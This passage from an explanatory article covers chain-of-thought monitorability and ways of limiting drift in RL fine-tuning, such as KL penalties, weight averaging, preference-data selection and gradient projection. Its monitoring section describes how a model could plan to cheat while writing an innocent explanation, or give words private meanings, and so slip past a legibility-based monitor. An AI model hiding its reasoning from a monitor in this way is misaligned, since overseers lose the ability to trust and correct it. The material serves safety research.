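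A chain of thought that opened with the answer would score very well on this measure without explaining anything, so a second measure tracks how evenly the weaker models' first successes are spread over the text. The researchers also repeated the test using only the part of each chain of thought before the right answer first appeared, and the models' ranking stayed much the same.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but helps weak ones little.

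The evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility is weaker. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models, the two sets of ranks in the paper's summary table correlate at only about −0.17, with a standard error of about 0.3. There is a stronger correlation (0.68) between how long the reasoning is and how much it helps weaker models, so GPT-OSS-120B's low score may have a lot to do with its short reasoning.

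Transfer utility seems relevant to monitoring in some subjects. The researchers used a weak model as a monitor to judge whether chains of thought were right or wrong, including some with an error they had inserted. In maths, the errors the monitor flagged were more often real when the model being monitored had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. In the logic puzzles, the monitor raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility but did not catch more of their errors.

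In science, the correlation for inserted errors disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small model can check arithmetic but not a claim that depends on chemistry it doesn't know. So a low score from a weak reader may mean that the text is unclear or that the reader knows too little. Using several readers of different strengths would help distinguish between these explanations.

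Scores from ordinary reward models for individual chains of thought had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between −0.09 and 0.02), so a developer can't assume that a high score means useful reasoning.

### Readable but uninformative

A simpler test is to have a language model grade the reasoning for clarity and coherence, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues propose. This works for any subject, even when the correct answer isn't known. But the grading model can mistake difficult reasoning for garbled reasoning, as GPT-4o did in Jose's study. Including some difficult but well-written human proofs among the texts it grades would show how often this happens.

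A monitor may be unable to rely on reasoning text even if the text gets a perfect legibility score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may include the information in a form readers can't understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from information that is clearly stated. Legibility tests only detect the second kind of failure, so a model that plans to cheat on a task but writes an innocent explanation in perfect English will pass them.

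Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that a model can't hide all its reasoning in this way, because a sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the written text. That makes the text necessary for hard tasks, but the model could still give words a private meaning, and many harmful actions may not need much reasoning.

### What developers and evaluators report

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this limitation as reassuring, since a model that can't easily control its reasoning should find it harder to mislead a monitor. That argument applies to deliberate concealment but not to drift, which can make a model's reasoning hard to read even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

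The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, is more pessimistic. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that developers agree on standard tests of the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of reasoning and publish the results for each model. It also advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice" if they can avoid it. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks clear may learn to write a clear account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Its legibility score would then rise while the text became less informative, so a developer who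 rewards legibility also needs to test separately whether the reasoning still predicts what the model does.

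## Reducing drift and checking what it costs

If an audit traces a habit to a faulty part of the reward, as OpenAI's did with the goblins, the most direct remedy is to remove that part and filter the training data. Often nobody knows the cause, or there are many small causes, so developers also use general methods that limit how much a model changes. These methods reduce the reward somewhat, add some computing time, or do both. Developers usually encounter the KL penalty first, because most RLHF code already includes it.

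### Setting the KL penalty

The right β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a value copied from another project is a poor guide unless the rewards are on the same scale. It is safer to do short runs at several values of β and compare them on a reward-drift frontier.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe such a search in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using PPO with OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller β led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. The signs of collapse were shorter replies, unfinished sentences and a sudden drop in reward, all of which a developer can easily monitor.

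So in these runs the penalty did more than slow training down, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The two results are compatible because a penalty can keep an unstable run going long enough to reach a good policy, even if it doesn't improve a stable one.

The penalty also can't correct a flawed reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same reward, only within a smaller range.

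Instead of fixing β, a developer can choose a target for the KL and let the code adjust β. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a simple controller. After each batch, it calculates

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, e is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, so the controller can't stop a sudden collapse.

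If replies get longer, a fixed KL target per reply allows less divergence per token, while a fixed target per token allows more divergence over the whole reply. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* sets a KL budget of 0.3 nats per token, which would allow 60 nats in a 200-token reply.

A KL that stays near its target shows only that the controller works. To find out whether the penalty helped, a developer has to compare runs at the same KL, using human ratings or another measure of quality that training didn't use.

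### Whether to keep the penalty in RLVR

Several recent RLVR recipes leave out the penalty. The best known is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that RLHF should change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far, so the penalty is unnecessary.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAPO reached 50% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The paper adds its techniques one at a time and reports the score after each, but no step isolates the effect of removing the penalty. So we can't tell whether removing it helped, made no difference or did slight harm that the other changes outweighed.

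One of those other changes acts on drift directly. GRPO first averages the loss within each reply, so a token in a 10,000-token reply counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token reply. DAPO reports that very long replies often contained gibberish and repeated words, which this averaging penalised only weakly. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead. Accuracy rose by only 1 point, but DAPO reports that training became more stable and reply length grew in a healthier way.

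According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. To avoid this, ProRL, a recipe for long RLVR runs, keeps the KL penalty but from time to time replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It also resets the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

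NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with β set to just 0.0001. It suggests that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that have only been pretrained. NVIDIA's model had already learned to write coherent reasoning, so drift could do it more harm.

It is surprising that such a small penalty could matter. The recipe puts k3 in the loss, which adds

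β ( π₀/π − 1 )

to the push on each sampled token, where π₀ is now the current reference. The push from the reward is typically around 1 in size. If a token has become half as likely as under the reference, the penalty adds only 0.0001. It adds about 1 if the token has become 10,000 times less likely. The penalty therefore does almost nothing until the policy samples a token it has nearly abandoned, and then it can have a large effect.

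The NVIDIA team trained in eight stages. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first stage, so they reset the reference model and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. This is the clearest evidence for resets, though it doesn't show how much each of the two contributed. Later resets often came with other changes, such as new data or more replies per prompt.

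The penalty did not prevent every kind of drift. In the third stage, replies suddenly became much longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team fixed this by penalising replies that didn't end properly.

Scores rose in all five areas NVIDIA reports, with a gain of 18.1% in instruction following. But the training data covered all five, so these gains don't show what happened to abilities outside the reward. DAPO's main result has the same limitation, since the model was trained on maths and tested on a maths competition.

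*GUI-Libra* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, where automatic checks can only partly verify actions. Without a KL penalty, evaluation scores fell while the training reward rose, and the policy's entropy dropped sharply. A small penalty kept entropy stable and gave more consistent results. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, where some replies come from an older copy of the policy.

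A penalty can also be too strong. *ARMOR* (2026) penalized divergence from the best policy found so far and tried values of β up to 1.0. At 1.0, training was stable only because the policy could hardly move, so it couldn't explore enough to improve.

The penalty seems most useful when the check is incomplete or the starting model already writes well. Developers who care only about correct final answers may be able to do without it. Developers who also want readable reasoning, or want the model to keep its older skills, should train with and without the penalty, then compare equally accurate checkpoints on tests the reward doesn't cover.

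### Other ways to train

According to Lambert's textbook, many other forms of regularisation have appeared in research papers and then been dropped from the next generation of models. The three methods below are less common than the KL penalty, but each addresses one of its weaknesses.

Seeded iterated learning, which Lu, Singhal and colleagues proposed in 2020, limits drift by repeatedly teaching a fresh copy of the model. It works in rounds:

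1. Make a copy of the current model, called the teacher, and train it on the reward for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have the teacher produce outputs for a set of inputs.
3. Train the original model, the student, to imitate these outputs for a limited number of steps.
4. Discard the teacher and start the next round from the student.

The method relies on the student learning the teacher's regular, useful behaviour faster than its oddities. That is plausible for rare errors, but a habit that appears in most of the teacher's outputs is easy to imitate, so the method should work less well against it. Each round also needs extra generation and training. In a follow-up, the same group reported that models trained this way were worse at predicting human text than models trained jointly on the task and human examples. A developer who tries the method should therefore measure perplexity on human text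 as well as the task score.

Distribution matching first specifies how often each kind of output should appear. Korbak and colleagues compare this with reward maximisation in the study that included the "WikiLeaks" task. For a pass-or-fail condition, the target is the starting model's distribution with every failing text removed. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the target to the policy.

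Suppose two texts pass, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 3% and 1%. The target gives them 75% and 25%. If the policy currently gives them 90% and 10%, ordinary reinforcement learning treats them equally, since both earn a reward of 1. Distribution matching instead weights each sampled text by its starting probability divided by its current probability:

- The first text gets 0.03/0.9 = 0.033.
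- The second gets 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

The average weight over the policy's samples is 0.04. Subtracting it leaves −0.007 for the first text and +0.06 for the second, so training makes the second more likely until the policy produces the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. This prevents the self-reinforcing collapse that can happen when several answers earn the same reward.

Subtracting a baseline such as this average comes from reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues found that it made the texts meet the condition more often, made training more stable with small batches, and reduced the number of samples needed. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lies between the two approaches, because it too has a definite target distribution.

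The method's main drawback is noise, because the weight for a whole text is a product over its tokens. A 1% difference per token becomes a factor of more than 400 million over 2,000 tokens, so the method is much easier to use on the study's 40-token passages than on long chains of thought. To check that it has worked, a developer can measure how many texts meet the condition and whether they are as varied as the starting model's texts that meet it.

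Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Degeneration-free Policy Optimization* that PPO with a KL penalty can still produce unnatural text. The penalty is summed over a reply, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty from a few very odd tokens. Before raising or lowering a token's probability, their method checks whether the change could move the policy away from the starting model and, if so, leaves that token out of the update. It also handles increases and decreases separately.

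They report better scores and natural text on three tasks: continuing a text, making text less toxic, and writing sentences from a set of everyday concepts. The method needed no extra search for settings, so it could remove the need to tune β. But a model that needs to learn a new way of writing may have to make some of the changes the method blocks. Since the method restricts distance from the starting model, a low KL wouldn't show that it had preserved quality. Blind human ratings of fluency would be better evidence.

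### Averaging weights after training

A developer can also reduce drift after training, by averaging the weights of the trained model θ and the starting model θ₀:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

This gives the starting model when α = 0 and the trained model when α = 1. Trying another value of α requires no further training, but each mix has to be tested separately because half the change in weights may not produce half the change in behaviour.

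Lin and colleagues compared averaging with other remedies on OpenLLaMA. Most of their tests used rejection sampling, in which the model writes 32 replies to each prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, and a moving-average method that Lin and colleagues attribute to the Elastic Reset team. In separate PPO runs, averaging also clearly beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

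They also tried mixing in pretraining text, as the InstructGPT team had done. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, mixing beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. The added text was about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the model's original training data, so it may have contained few examples of some abilities.

Lin and colleagues then tried a different α for each third of the model's layers. Averaging only the lowest third improved both the reward and the older abilities. They suggest that low layers represent basic features of language that both kinds of task need. Their full method keeps the mean α fixed and chooses the three values that give the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward replies from the trained model.

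The table shows its effect on two public chat models from the Zephyr family. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the chat model's replies better than those of a GPT-4 model.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
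| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose slightly. The test has 805 prompts, so the standard error of the 1.2-point difference in win rate could be as high as 1.4 points. The table leaves out the models' scores before preference training, so it doesn't show the share of the alignment tax that averaging recovered.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without lowering the reward. By their formula, that model would be 80% starting weights, and it would be surprising if it kept the whole reward, so they may have meant 20% starting weights. Testing another mix takes little compute, so trying several values is better than copying this one.

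Averaging may also help with calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2026) found averages of two models that recovered much of the calibration lost in preference training and were more accurate than either original.

### Choosing the preference data

Some training examples cause more forgetting than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* looks for them in data for DPO, not reinforcement learning, and scores each pair of preferred and rejected replies on three features:

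- **How strongly the starting model favours one reply.** If it already favours the preferred reply, the pair teaches little. If it strongly favours the rejected one, learning the pair requires a large change.
- **The difference in length.** With a large difference, length can have more influence on the update than quality does.
- **How similar the words are to those in general-ability tests.** Similar text is more likely to affect the same weights.

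To test the first feature, the researchers divided the pairs into five equal groups and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. The average score on five general benchmarks fell by 0.08 points with the lowest-risk group and by 3.48 with the highest-risk group. When they grouped the pairs by length instead, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points.

Their full method, BALIGN, combines the three scores and keeps the safest 5% of the pairs. The table gives results for the same Llama model trained to be harmless. The gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

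| Pairs used | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Nearly all of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since training on a random 5% of the data reduced it almost as much. BALIGN's main advantage here was its larger gain in preference accuracy. But a model can give the preferred reply a higher probability without writing better replies, so a developer would still need people to compare the outputs.

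Scoring the pairs takes little compute, at most one pass through the starting model. But the word-similarity feature uses text from the same benchmarks that measure forgetting, and the researchers tuned their settings on held-out parts of those benchmarks. The method might therefore be less effective at protecting abilities these benchmarks don't test.

### Removing the part of an update that harms old skills

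Sun and colleagues change the update itself. They collect a few hundred examples of the abilities they want to keep and calculate the gradient for each ability, which shows how a change in the weights would affect the model's loss on those examples. They then remove the part of the safety-training gradient that lies along the directions of these gradients.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. The safety gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient for truthfulness points along (1, 0). Removing the shared part leaves (0, 4). A small step in that direction still improves safety and leaves the truthfulness loss unchanged, at least to a first approximation. With several abilities, the calculation is

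g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

where g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the ability gradients. These gradients change during training, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised finetuning.

They protected two abilities, helpfulness and truthfulness. The table compares their method with two other remedies after supervised finetuning and DPO, again without reinforcement learning. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and IFEval measures instruction following.

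| Method | Qwen StrongReject | Qwen IFEval | Llama StrongReject | Llama IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 |
| Averaging weights | 73.4 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Mixing in general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 75.7 | 59.2 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 57.7 |

Projection kept almost all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions without worsening its StrongReject score. For Llama, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, while averaging recovered 19 but reduced safety much more. Averaging therefore looks less attractive here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, although a different mix might have done better.

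Even with projection, Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 70.6%, while ordinary training lowered it only to 72.1%. When the researchers protected only helpfulness in a DPO run, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA's factual questions, compared with 3.4% when they also protected truthfulness.

The paper's summary figure for Qwen, an average gain, rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. It is the average percentage change over ten tests, so tests with low starting scores dominate it. SimpleQA, where the final scores were 0.5% and 3.0%, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores alongside the average.

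The method takes extra time. Supervised finetuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

### Choosing between two checkpoints

Suppose a developer has trained a writing assistant with RLHF and must choose between two checkpoints. The numbers in this example are invented. Fluency is the share of blind comparisons in which raters find the checkpoint's reply better written than the starting model's, counting ties as half.

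| Measure | Starting model | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| KL per reply, in nats | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Fluency | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| Following instructions | 75 | 74 | 68 |
| Science questions | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Translation | 36 | 35 | 34 |

Before training, the developer decided that fluency must stay above 45% and that no ability may fall by more than 3 points. B breaks the second rule because its score for following instructions fell by 7 points. Each change in ability has a standard error of 1.5 points, so this drop is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. B's higher KL is a reason to read more of its replies, but not to reject it.

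B might still be worth reconsidering if its extra reward meant much better replies, so the developer asks raters to compare A and B on 400 new prompts. The raters prefer B 51% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points, which shows no clear benefit from the extra 0.4 of reward. If they had preferred B 65% of the time, trying to repair B might have made sense.

Averaging B with the starting model takes no further training, so the developer tries nine mixes anyway. The best mix has a reward of 1.3, scores 73 for following instructions and meets every other limit, so it looks slightly better than A.

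But the developer chose this mix by its scores on these tests, so part of its lead may be luck. Repeating the test with new questions would remove that luck. But if the test checks only rules such as word limits, the developer may still have picked a mix that obeys word limits and ignores requests about tone. A drift measure becomes a target when people use it to choose settings, just as it does when they put it in the reward, as DeepSeek did with language consistency.

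The developer therefore needs at least one test of a different kind that was not used in training or tuning. Here, the test is a set of requests for a particular tone, and raters score the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. The starting model scores 70, A scores 69 and the mix scores 63, so the developer releases A. If the developer instead tries more mixes until one does well on tone, that test has become a target too, and the developer will need a new one to check the final choice.
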